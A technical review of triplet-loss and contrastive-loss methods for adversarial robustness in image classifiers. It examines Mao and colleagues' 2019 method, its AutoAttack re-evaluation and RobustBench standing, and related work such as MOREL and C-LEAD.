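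More recently, *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) penalised the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, aiming to improve accuracy with limited labels rather than robustness. The full method gained about 1.7 to 1.8 points of clean accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In other classification experiments with the framework, accuracy was near zero under AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. Alqithami also constructs a counterexample to show that the arrangement of clean representations alone cannot guarantee robustness, and describes earlier findings that small adversarial perturbations break up this arrangement in non-robust networks, while in robust networks the clean and perturbed arrangements stay aligned. To produce that alignment, an objective has to include attacked images in the distances it penalises, and the training attack has to be strong enough to find the harmful ones.

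## Triplet loss adversarial training in image classifiers

Triplet loss adversarial training adds a triplet loss to ordinary adversarial training, with an attacked image as the anchor. The loss therefore acts on the distances between attacked images and other images, unlike class-centre losses computed only from clean images. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and reported that it resists unseen types of attack better than adversarial training or adversarial logit pairing.

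An independent test with AutoAttack, using the same threat model as training, later confirmed about 70% of the method's gain over adversarial training. The evidence for robustness to unseen attacks comes only from tests by Mao and colleagues, and the largest gain in those tests was against an attack that stopped after two steps.

### How PGD moves representations

Mao and colleagues first examined how PGD changes a classifier's internal representations. They took representations from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, and plotted them with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors onto a plane so that close neighbours stay close. In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, attacked truck images that the network mistook for birds landed in the middle of the cluster of real bird images. Adversarial training and logit pairing kept some of the attacked truck images out of the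 bird cluster, but most still lay inside it.

One of the paper's reviewers (NeurIPS, 2019) found this shift unsurprising because the attack is designed to push the network towards a wrong answer. The objection is fair. The class scores are a linear function of the penultimate representation, so an attack can't change the scores without moving the representation.

To measure the size of the shift, Mao and colleagues divided the average distance between attacked images and clean images of their true class by the average distance among those clean images. A ratio of 1 means that attacked images are, on average, as close to the clean images as the clean images are to each other. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ratio was 3.60 for the undefended network, 2.31 with logit pairing, 1.34 with adversarial training and 1.19 with the triplet loss.

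These ratios are only a loose guide to robustness. The logit-paired network had a much worse ratio than the adversarially trained one, yet its robust accuracy was slightly higher. Robustness depends on whether the attack moves each image across a class boundary, and an average over all images can obscure that.

### The training objective

The method minimises three terms together:

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_{\text{ce}}(x_a', y) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{trip}}(x_a', x_p, x_n) + \lambda_2\big(\|h(x_a')\|_2 + \|h(x_p)\|_2 + \|h(x_n)\|_2\big)\Big].$$

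Here $x_a'$ is the attacked version of training image $x_a$, whose class is $y$. The first term is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, as in adversarial training. The second term is the triplet loss. Its anchor is $x_a'$, its positive is a clean image $x_p$ of the same class, and its negative is a clean image $x_n$ of another class. The third term penalises long representation vectors. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 2$, $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ and the triplet margin to 0.03.

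The triplet loss uses an angular distance between representations $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u \cdot v|}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

The distance is 0 for parallel vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones. Because of the absolute value, it is also 0 for opposite vectors, which is harmless in a layer whose activations are never negative. The distance does not depend on vector length, so enlarging every representation does not help the network satisfy the margin. The norm term still helps the cross-entropy, since shorter representations keep the class scores smaller and make saturation less likely.

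Mao and colleagues applied the triplet loss to the penultimate layer for two reasons. Only a linear layer and a softmax follow it, so a small change there has a limited effect on the output. It also has more dimensions than the class scores (640 versus 10 in their CIFAR-10 network), so it should keep more information about the image.

One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of clean images, and for each one a random clean image of the same class to serve as its positive.
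2. Attack the first batch with PGD to produce the anchors.
3. Draw a separate set of clean images, 500 of them on CIFAR-10, and choose for each anchor the nearest image of a different class as its negative.
4. Compute the three terms and update the weights.

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, each anchor had two positives, which gave two triplet terms with the same negative.

Using the attacked image as the anchor matters because the anchor appears in both distances of the triplet loss. Training therefore pulls the attacked image towards its true class and pushes it away from the nearest wrong one. If the clean image were the anchor and the attacked image the positive, the loss would only pull the attacked image towards the clean one, and it would push the clean image away from the wrong class.

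A negative contributes a gradient only if it is close enough to the anchor. But searching the whole training set for the nearest negative would be slow, and very hard negatives can slow convergence. Taking the nearest image in a random set of a few hundred is a compromise.

The PGD attack in step 2 maximises only the cross-entropy, because Mao and colleagues left out the triplet term to save computation. This departs from the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, in which the attack maximises the same loss that the weight update minimises. Another allowed perturbation might move the representation closer to a wrong class while raising the cross-entropy less, and the training would never compute the triplet loss on it. The worst perturbations for the two losses are probably similar, since the class scores depend linearly on the representation, but Mao and colleagues did not measure how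 much they differ.

### A worked triplet

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that representations have two dimensions, the anchor is an attacked image of a truck, and the possible negatives are one image of a bird and one of a ship.

| Image | Representation | Angle from anchor | Distance from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked truck (anchor) | (3, 4) | – | – |
| Clean truck (positive) | (4, 3) | 16° | 0.040 |
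| Clean bird | (5, 12) | 14° | 0.031 |
| Clean ship | (0, 5) | 37° | 0.200 |

The distance to the positive is $1 - (3\cdot4 + 4\cdot3)/(5\cdot5) = 1 - 0.96 = 0.040$. The attack has turned the truck's representation so far that it is now closer to the bird than to the other truck.

The bird is the nearest image of another class, so it becomes the negative. With a margin of 0.03 the triplet loss is

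$$\max(0,\; 0.040 - 0.031 + 0.03) = 0.039.$$

With the ship as the negative, the expression inside the maximum would be $0.040 - 0.200 + 0.03 = -0.13$. The loss would then be zero, so the network would learn nothing about the bird from this triplet.

Now suppose the network gives the attacked image a probability of 0.5 for "truck". The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$, the weighted triplet loss is $2 \times 0.039 = 0.078$, and the weighted norm term is $0.001 \times (5 + 5 + 13) = 0.023$. The total is about 0.79, most of which is cross-entropy.

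If training turns the anchor by 8° towards the positive, to $(3.5, 3.5)$, the distance to the clean truck falls to 0.010 and the distance to the bird rises to 0.075. The difference of 0.065 exceeds the margin of 0.03, so the triplet loss becomes zero. This margin is modest, because when the anchor and positive point in exactly the same direction, a negative about 14° away gives zero loss.

### Results under the training norm

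Mao and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing on CIFAR-10. All the models used the same wide residual network as Mądry and colleagues. The table shows accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a limit of 8/255. Both PGD attacks take 20 steps, and MIM, a variant of PGD that adds momentum to the gradient steps, takes 40. In the transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on another network, without using the gradients of the model under test.

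| Training | Clean | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 restarts | MIM | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% | 45.16% | 62.83% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% | 45.97% | 67.27% |
| Triplet loss | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% | 50.09% | 70.63% |
| Triplet loss, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% | 49.63% | 65.96% |
| Triplet loss, clean anchor | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% | 49.29% | 61.67% |

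Under PGD with 20 restarts, the triplet model kept 50.03% accuracy, 4.8 percentage points more than adversarial training and 4.05 more than logit pairing. Mao and colleagues report the gain over logit pairing as 4.12 points under that attack, but 4.12 is the difference in the MIM column (50.09% against 45.97%). This error is too small to affect the comparison.

Each accuracy is measured on 10,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about half a point, too small to explain a 4-point gap. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. Mao and colleagues say they repeated their MNIST experiments five times with little change, but they mention no repeats on CIFAR-10. Their study of the number of candidate negatives includes a model with 500 candidates, the same number as in the main experiment. That model reached 88.32% clean accuracy and 50.46% under one-start PGD, while the main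 model reached 86.21% and 51.59%. Unless the two models differed in some other setting, retraining alone can change these results by one or two points.

The gains were smaller on Tiny ImageNet and MNIST. On Tiny ImageNet, the triplet model kept 20.47% accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts, compared with 19.76% for logit pairing and 19.25% for adversarial training. Its largest gain over the better baseline under any attack was 0.84 percentage points, under MIM. Its clean accuracy was 40.89%, compared with 44.77% for adversarial training. The triplet model also had an advantage, because Mao and colleagues fine-tuned it from the adversarially trained network instead of training it from scratch. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, the triplet loss raised accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts from 94.93% to 96.79%.

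A second NeurIPS reviewer objected to testing on a single network design. The published paper includes two more, with mixed results. On MNIST with a fully connected network, triplet loss training beat logit pairing by 1.75 points under PGD and by 4.27 points under C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that works on differences between class scores. On CIFAR-10 with a plain convolutional network, it led by 0.06 points under PGD (35.38% against 35.32%), so the 4-point gain on CIFAR-10 appeared with only one architecture.

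### What the ablations isolate

A triplet term with poorly chosen negatives can make a model appear robust while adding little real robustness. Under one-start PGD, the model trained with random negatives seemed nearly as good as the full method, with 49.94% accuracy. With 20 restarts, its accuracy fell to 45.55%, barely above adversarial training and slightly below logit pairing. Restarts lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by only half a point. The larger drop with random negatives suggests a bumpy loss surface like that of logit pairing.

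Using the clean image as the anchor lowered accuracy under 20-restart PGD from 50.03% to 49.15%. Judging by the two models with 500 candidates, a difference this small could be variation between runs.

Mao and colleagues also varied the number of candidate images they searched for the nearest negative. They concluded that robustness peaks at 500 to 1,000 candidates and that harder negatives reduce it, but the evidence is thin. Under one-start PGD, accuracy was 50.71% with 250 candidates, 50.46% with 500, 51.22% with 1,000 and 50.20% with 2,000. These differences are no larger than the gap between the two models trained with 500 candidates. The comparison also omits the 20-restart attack, the only one that revealed the weakness of random negatives. Searching more candidates more clearly slowed training, with one step taking 1.8 seconds with a random negative, 2.7 with 500 candidates and 6.0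 with 2,000.

On MNIST, the settings of the triplet loss had little effect on accuracy under 100-step PGD, which stayed between 96.3% and 97.0% for triplet weights from 0.025 to 4. A margin of zero gave 96.60%, compared with 96.72% for the best margin. Moving the loss to an early layer lowered accuracy to 96.14%, and moving it to the class scores gave 96.34%.

The lack of sensitivity to the triplet weight makes it unclear whether the triplet term causes the gain. Accuracy was 94.82% with a weight of zero and 96.31% with a weight of only 0.025. But 94.82% is also the accuracy of the adversarial-training baseline in the main MNIST results, so the zero-weight model is probably that baseline. Triplet training also differs from the baseline by penalising the norm of representations and adding random noise to the clean images. Mao and colleagues do not report a model with the noise and the norm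 penalty but no triplet term, which would separate these effects.

### Results under unseen norms

To test protection against unseen attacks, Mao and colleagues took models trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and attacked them under other norms. Some of the attack algorithms were also new to the models. JSMA makes large changes to a few influential pixels, with a limit on the $\ell_0$ norm, the number of changed values. DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and repeats. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

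| Attack | Norm | Adversarial training | Logit pairing | Triplet loss | Gain over better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | $\ell_0$ | 40.4% | 36.9% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| PGD | $\ell_2$ | 36.8% | 38.6% | 41.1% | 2.5 |
| C&W | $\ell_2$ | 50.0% | 51.2% | 53.5% | 2.3 |
| DeepFool | $\ell_2$ | 67.7% | 43.5% | 80.8% | 13.1 |

Mao and colleagues summarise these results as an improvement of up to 13.1 points, which is the figure for DeepFool. They ran DeepFool for only two steps, too few to lower the triplet model's accuracy much (from 86.2% to 80.8%). DeepFool normally continues until the label changes, and the useful measurement is how much it had to change the image. They give no size limit for that change. Accuracy after two steps mostly reflects how good the linear approximation is near the original image, and a network whose scores curve so that the first steps fall short will look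 robust.

The baseline results under DeepFool are also odd. Logit pairing beats adversarial training under the other two $\ell_2$ attacks but falls 24 points behind it under DeepFool. This reversal is so sharp that DeepFool is probably measuring something other than resistance to small $\ell_2$ changes.

PGD was the strongest $\ell_2$ attack in these tests, so accuracy under PGD is the best available estimate of $\ell_2$ robustness. It was 41.1% for the triplet model, 38.6% for logit pairing and 36.8% for adversarial training. These figures come from attacks of only ten steps, as did the misleading early results for logit pairing and the prototype loss. The accuracies are also hard to compare with other work because the paper gives the $\ell_2$ limit as 32 without naming a scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, that is about a quarter of the standard limit on RobustBench.

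Under PGD, the triplet model beat the better baseline by 4.05 points for the norm used in training and 2.5 points for the new one. It beat adversarial training alone by 4.8 and 4.3 points, respectively. These gains are consistent with the simple explanation that a somewhat more robust network is also more robust under neighbouring norms. They are not evidence that the triplet loss gives special protection against unseen attacks.

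The JSMA result is harder to dismiss. Mao and colleagues used only 1,000 images because the attack is slow, but the 8.2-point gain is still well above the sampling error of about 2 points for the difference between two models. However, JSMA chooses its pixels greedily, and a better search within the same limit might eliminate the gain, so the result applies only to this algorithm, not to every $\ell_0$ change of that size.

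On MNIST, the new norms barely tested robustness to unseen attacks. The $\ell_2$ limit for PGD and C&W was 0.1. No pixel can change by more than the $\ell_2$ length of the whole perturbation, so these attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.1, while training had covered changes of up to 0.3. If both limits use the same 0–1 pixel scale, the supposedly unseen attacks searched a small part of the set that the models had trained on. The reported gain of up to 1.10 points is over logit pairing, the weaker baseline, and the gain over adversarial training is 0.77 points.

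A third NeurIPS reviewer asked why the work concentrated on the $\ell_\infty$ norm and whether the method would work with others. The $\ell_0$ and $\ell_2$ tests answer this only in part, because Mao and colleagues never trained models on attacks in those norms. They also did not test changes such as warping, fog or rotation, so their results don't show whether the method protects against the kinds of unseen attack that differ most from the training attack.

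### Detecting attacked images

*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* also states in its abstract that the learned representation detects "previously unseen adversarial samples". The samples in this experiment were unseen in that their perturbations were larger than those used in training, but they were also generated with PGD under the same norm.

The detector depends on misclassified attacked images landing at the edge of the wrong class's cluster instead of in its middle. Mao and colleagues fitted one Gaussian distribution per class to the representations of a mixture of clean and attacked images. The detector computes a new image's confidence score from the class whose Gaussian gives it the highest density, and rejects images with low scores. On CIFAR-10, they fitted the detector with attacks at 8/255 and tested it on 10,000 clean images and 10,000 images attacked at 25/255, about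 three times as large.

They scored the detector by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random clean image above a random attacked one. The triplet representation raised this area by up to 6.45 points on CIFAR-10, 3.69 on MNIST and 1.37 on Tiny ImageNet.

Distance measurements support the explanation for CIFAR-10. For attacked images that fooled the network, Mao and colleagues compared the distance from the wrong class with the typical distance within that class. At 25/255, the ratio was 1.39 for the triplet model, 1.21 for logit pairing and 1.01 for adversarial training, so the triplet model's misclassified images were relatively farther from the wrong class. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratios were all about 0.97, which fits the small gain in detection there.

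This test gives little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who knows about it. The PGD attack maximised cross-entropy and did not control where the image's representation ended up once the label was wrong. An informed attacker could add the Gaussian score to the attack's objective and search for a perturbation that places the image in the middle of the wrong cluster. A limit of 25/255 allows a wide search. Mao and colleagues did not try this attack, so their gain applies to attackers who don't know that the detector exists.

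### Re-evaluation with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published defences, including the triplet model, which Mao and colleagues had sent them. The triplet model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 was 47.41%, down from the reported 50.03%. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, 3.4 points lower than the triplet model. In the original tests, the triplet model had led adversarial training by 4.8 points.

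The attacks used by Mao and colleagues slightly overstated the triplet model's robustness. Its accuracy was 49.65% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, but 47.44% under the version that uses the difference of logits ratio. The same two attacks differed by only half a point on the model of Mądry and colleagues. The triplet loss appears to make cross-entropy slightly less effective as an attack objective, but the effect is tiny compared with the collapse of the prototype and clean-trained Max-Mahalanobis models.

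The other components show no sign of serious gradient masking. The triplet model kept 56.98% accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack, well above its accuracy under the gradient-based attacks, as is normal when gradients are useful. Its accuracy under FAB was 47.91%. Combining all four attacks lowered accuracy only 0.03 points further than the strongest one alone, so the other three fooled the model on almost no images that the strongest one missed.

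The remaining gap shows that this network is more robust than the baseline under a good standard attack, but it does not prove that the triplet loss is the reason. Mao and colleagues' adversarial-training baseline has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, the same figure Croce and Hein obtained for the model that Mądry and colleagues released. The baseline is probably that model, in which case the two networks may differ in more than the loss. Mao and colleagues trained for 55,000 steps and stopped 5,000 steps after lowering the learning rate. Stopping early can itself improve robustness, because adversarially trained networks can overfit and lose robust accuracy when trained too long.

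Other models in the AutoAttack comparison show how much such choices matter. A ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training, released in a software library, kept 49.25% accuracy. A wider residual network that Rice, Wong and Kolter trained adversarially for their 2020 work on overfitting kept 53.42%. Both beat the triplet model without using a representation-space term. So did TRADES, which Mao and colleagues described as concurrent work and did not use as a baseline. These results support the third NeurIPS reviewer's complaint that two baselines were too few.

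There seems to be no published attack tailored to the triplet term. Triplet loss training is not among the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke with hand-designed attacks. RobustBench records no attack on the triplet model stronger than AutoAttack, and none of the three NeurIPS reviewers asked for one.

This omission matters less than it would for many defences, because the triplet loss is used only in training and the finished model is an ordinary classifier. AutoAttack maximises loss functions based on the scores that decide the label, so it attacks the classifier's decision directly. A feature adversary, which targets the representation itself, might still find some errors that AutoAttack missed, but the existing attacks give such similar results that a collapse in accuracy seems unlikely. The omission matters more for the detector, which runs alongside the classifier, because an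 attacker has to defeat both.

Croce and Hein tested the triplet model with new attack algorithms, but only under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and at the perturbation size used in training. The $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and detection results have had no comparable check, so the part of the original claim about new norms and larger perturbations is still unconfirmed.

### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the triplet model 77th of 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, and the model of Mądry and colleagues 79th. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 models, which date from 2018 to 2024. This mean is 6 percentage points above the triplet model's accuracy.

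The model from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) ranks first on RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it as the leader in June. Bunzel instead names MeanSparse as the leader because it has a higher raw AutoAttack score, 75.28%. MeanSparse makes a trained network's features sparser, and this step stays in the model when it runs, so an attack has to account for it. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second because a version of PGD that works around the sparsifying step lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

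Most of the progress in robustness has come from larger networks and more training data. The leading model is 26 points more robust than the triplet model, while the triplet loss added at most 3.4 points to its baseline. The leading model is a much larger residual network than the triplet model and was trained adversarially with 300 million additional synthetic images. Several others near the top also use tens of millions. Nobody has published a test of whether the triplet loss would still improve robustness in a network of that size, where the extra data may already provide the same benefit.

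More scale may not solve the problem either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robust accuracy from model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. According to these laws, current methods would level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited computation.

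## Other triplet and contrastive losses: does protection carry over between attack families?

Mao and colleagues tested their triplet model mostly with attacks close to the one used in training. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar loss and used a harder test, training models on one family of attacks and testing them with another. Protection carried over poorly from weaker attacks to stronger ones. Later researchers replaced the triplet with contrastive losses, which compare an image with many others at once. One of these methods shows a clear gain under AutoAttack, but its published tests use the same norm as its training.

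### A triplet loss tested across attack families

Li and colleagues divide attacks into two families. Their gradient-based family contains FGSM, a variant that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, and iterated versions of both, all with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. Their optimisation-based family contains only C&W, which also uses gradients but searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

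The training loss for a batch of $k$ images is

$$\frac{1}{(1+\lambda_1)k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\ell(x_i,y_i)+\lambda_1\,\ell(x_i',y_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\big(0,\;\|f(x_i')-f(x_i)\|_\infty-\|f(x_i')-f(x_i^n)\|_\infty+m\big).$$

The first sum is cross-entropy on each clean image $x_i$ and its attacked copy $x_i'$. The second is a triplet loss on $f$, the output of the last fully connected layer. As in Mao and colleagues' method, the attacked image is the anchor, but here the positive is its own clean original. The negative $x_i^n$ comes from the class that the network wrongly assigns to the attacked image. With only two classes, this is the other class. This is the right class to push away from, but the negative is a random member of it instead of the nearest one. The distance also depends on the scale of the outputs, unlike Mao and colleagues' angular distance.

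The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 after ten rounds of adversarial training with and without the triplet term. An undefended network had error rates of 90.1% under FGSM and 99.2% under C&W.

| Attacks used in training | FGSM, no triplet | FGSM, triplet | C&W, no triplet | C&W, triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 50.3% | 41.8% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| C&W | 81.9% | 62.8% | 43.0% | 35.7% |
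| Both families | 63.7% | 44.3% | 61.1% | 44.4% |

Li and colleagues write that their method, when trained on gradient-based attacks, has "almost no robustness against optimization-based attacks". The triplet term barely changed this. It lowered error under the C&W attack by 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.1 points on a dataset of cats and dogs, and raised it by 0.6 points on MNIST.

Training on C&W gave some protection against FGSM, and adding the triplet term cut the error from 81.9% to 62.8%. The triplet term also helped on the other two datasets. Li and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that C&W is the stronger attack and its examples give more information about where the class boundary lies. That is plausible, but it means that protection carried over only from a strong attack to a weak one, since FGSM is a single-step attack and relatively easy to resist.

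The ensemble version trains on both families and on examples made against several networks. Li and colleagues recommend it for unknown attacks, and it gives the most even protection across attacks. But most of the protection against C&W came from adding C&W to the training mixture, which cut the error from 98.8% to 61.1% without a triplet term. Adding the triplet term cut it further to 44.4%. The term seems to strengthen protection against attack families already in the mixture rather than extend it to new ones.

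The variety of source networks is another ingredient, but the table doesn't isolate its effect because every model in it had the same variety. Li and colleagues also tested examples made against a network left out of training, which they call "unknown" attacks. On these attacks, the ensemble with the triplet term had an error rate of 50.9% under FGSM and 47.3% under C&W, slightly worse than before. Only the source network was new in this test, and the attack algorithms were the same ones used in training.

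None of these figures is a reliable measure of robustness. The stated perturbation limit for the gradient-based attacks is 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With perturbations that large, an error rate of 41.8% reflects the weakness of FGSM more than the strength of the defence. Li and colleagues call the attacks white-box but also describe them as transferred from known models, so they may not have regenerated the adversarial examples against the finished network.

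### Gains on defences that mask gradients

Li and colleagues also added their triplet term to existing defences, including thermometer encoding. This encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in steps, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD has no useful gradient to follow.

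On CIFAR-10, the triplet term cut the error under FGSM from 37.1% to 27.6% after one round of adversarial training and from 20.0% to 15.1% after seven. After seven rounds, it also cut the error under LS-PGA, a version of PGD adapted to the encoded inputs, from 20.9% to 13.4%.

These gains are weak evidence because the attacks were already known to fail on this defence. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claim that thermometer encoding with adversarial training keeps 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, close to the 79.1% that Li and colleagues measured without the triplet term. Athalye's team then ran the network normally but replaced the encoding's staircase function with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% they list for plain adversarial training. They attribute the weakness to training against LS-PGA, which gave the model no chance to adapt to a stronger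 attack. A triplet term whose anchors come from a weak attack has the same limitation.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the thermometer model with the triplet term had an error of 43.0% when the attacked images were generated on a different network, compared with 13.4% under a direct white-box attack. Error on clean images was also higher in the transfer experiment (17.7% against 7.2%), which explains part of the difference but not most of it. A transferred attack that causes more errors than a white-box one is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

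The other two defences in this group have similar problems. The first randomly resizes and pads each image, and Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero. Even under the original, weaker attacks, the triplet term did not always help, and in one test on an ImageNet network it raised the error under DeepFool from 30.6% to 41.6%. The second defence, Defense-GAN, replaces an image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, and Athalye and colleagues partially broke it.

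### Invariance attacks

All the attacks so far change the model's answer while the true class stays the same. An invariance attack does the reverse. It changes what the image shows, for instance by turning a handwritten 3 into an 8, while the model keeps its old answer. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, call the ordinary kind a sensitivity attack. If $f(x)$ is the model's label and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ the label that a perfect judge would give, the two kinds of adversarial example $x^*$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ satisfy:

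- Sensitivity: $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ although $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$.
- Invariance: $f(x^*) = f(x)$ although $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$.

Pulling representations together can make invariance attacks easier. Suppose the allowed set around a 3 contains an image $x^*$ that a person would read as an 8. A training term that drives the distance $d(h(x'),h(x))$ to zero over the whole set makes $h(x^*)$ equal to $h(x)$, so the later layers must label both images as a 3. Adversarial training without such a term has the same problem. If the model correctly classifies $x^*$ as an 8, the training attack treats this as an error, and the weight update penalises it. Ovalle and colleagues cite Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) for the finding that training against $\ell_p$-bounded sensitivity attacks makes models less resistant to invariance attacks.

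Ovalle and colleagues tried to reduce both weaknesses with two triplet terms. Both terms use the clean image as the anchor, an image of another class as the negative, and the same angular distance as Mao and colleagues. The positive is a sensitivity example made with FGSM in the first term and an invariance example in the second. The table shows accuracy on MNIST, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Invariance |
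|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With the sensitivity term | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| With both terms | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

The sensitivity term alone lowered accuracy on invariance examples by 3.2 percentage points, which looks like the predicted harm. Adding the second term raised accuracy to 2.1 points above the baseline.

However, Ovalle and colleagues do not state which label counts as correct in the last column, and its meaning depends on this. An invariance example has, by definition, a new true class, yet the second term uses it as a positive, so training pulls it towards the clean image of its old class. If the old label counts as correct, higher accuracy means that the model's prediction more often stays the same despite the change, which is what an invariance attack exploits. If the new label counts, the gain is real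 but surprising, because the second term pulls the example towards the old class. In either case the invariance attack was not unseen, since the training included examples of it. Ovalle and colleagues call their results preliminary.

A related drawback appears even without invariance attacks. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) examined a simple penalty that pulls the representations of clean and attacked images together. In its experiments, the penalty gave a cosine similarity of 0.9985 between the two, the highest of all the methods compared, but left the classes relatively poorly separated. The paper's own method achieved both high similarity and high accuracy, so the drawback is avoidable.

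### From triplets to contrastive losses

A contrastive loss replaces the single negative of a triplet with a whole batch of images. For an attacked image with representation $z'$, and a set $P$ of images that should lie near it, a common form is

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{s(z',z_p)}}{\sum_{n} e^{s(z',z_n)}},$$

where $s$ is a similarity, such as the cosine divided by a constant, and $n$ runs over the images in the batch. The loss is small when the positives are much more similar to $z'$ than everything else is. Because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is close to its largest exponent, each term is roughly $\max\big(0,\max_n s(z',z_n)-s(z',z_p)\big)$. This is a triplet loss with no margin, in which the negative is whichever other image lies closest.

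Contrastive learning on clean images does not make a network robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares seven networks that learned their representations without labels, some with contrastive losses. All seven had accuracy above 90% on clean CIFAR-10 images, but none exceeded 0.03% under one of the PGD settings. The usual remedy is to generate an adversarial copy of each image with PGD and treat it as a positive, as *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes for the contrastive method SimCLR.

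### MOREL

*MOREL* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024) adds two representation terms to an existing form of adversarial training, either TRADES or MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images. During training, an extra module maps the network's features to 128 dimensions and lets features of the same class interact. One term raises the cosine similarity between the features of each clean image and those of its attacked copy. The other is a contrastive loss that pulls together the features of all images in a class. Hotegni and Peitz discard the module after training, so an attacker faces an ordinary classifier.

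The MOREL paper compares its method with TRADES and MART on a wide residual network under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for the checkpoint that did best against PGD during training. The average is over FGSM, C&W and PGD at two lengths, and the last column gives the same average at the end of training.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | Average | Average, final |
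|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.66% | 54.22% | 44.94% | 53.69% | 52.24% |
| MOREL with TRADES | 85.36% | 54.33% | 45.17% | 54.01% | 53.18% |
| MART | 82.58% | 56.36% | 47.26% | 55.61% | 52.57% |
| MOREL with MART | 82.72% | 56.46% | 47.86% | 56.00% | 55.31% |

At the best checkpoints, MOREL improved average accuracy under attack by less than half a point. The gain was larger at the end of training, up to 2.7 points, which suggests that MOREL reduces overfitting. However, stopping early achieves most of this without a new loss. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, MOREL with MART had the highest clean accuracy, but its average accuracy under attack at the best checkpoint was 28.93%, compared with 29.74% for plain TRADES.

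The contrastive term probably contributed little even to these gains. Hotegni and Peitz multiply it by $10^{-5}$ inside a robustness loss that has a weight of about 0.1, so its coefficient in the total loss is about one in a million. They also train on batches of eight images. With 100 classes, each image shares its class with only 0.07 others in the batch on average, so the term mostly pulls together an image and its attacked copy. TRADES and MART kept their original training settings, so batch size and learning rate could also explain small differences.

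Hotegni and Peitz conclude that MOREL generalises across attack types, but all their attacks use the same norm and perturbation size as training, and they report no AutoAttack result. Their retrained TRADES model kept 44.94% accuracy under their C&W attack, about 8 points less than the published TRADES model keeps under AutoAttack at almost the same perturbation limit. A ten-iteration attack should not be that much stronger than AutoAttack, so either the retrained model was weaker or the C&W perturbations exceeded the limit. An AutoAttack result would have helped show which.

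### An "unseen" attack that was too weak

*C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) tests on an unseen attack, FGSM, that is weaker than the PGD and C&W attacks used in training. It trains an encoder with a contrastive loss that pairs each clean image with a PGD copy and a C&W copy, then freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on top. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.03, the largest network kept 68.67% accuracy under PGD, 59.85% under C&W and 55.28% under FGSM.

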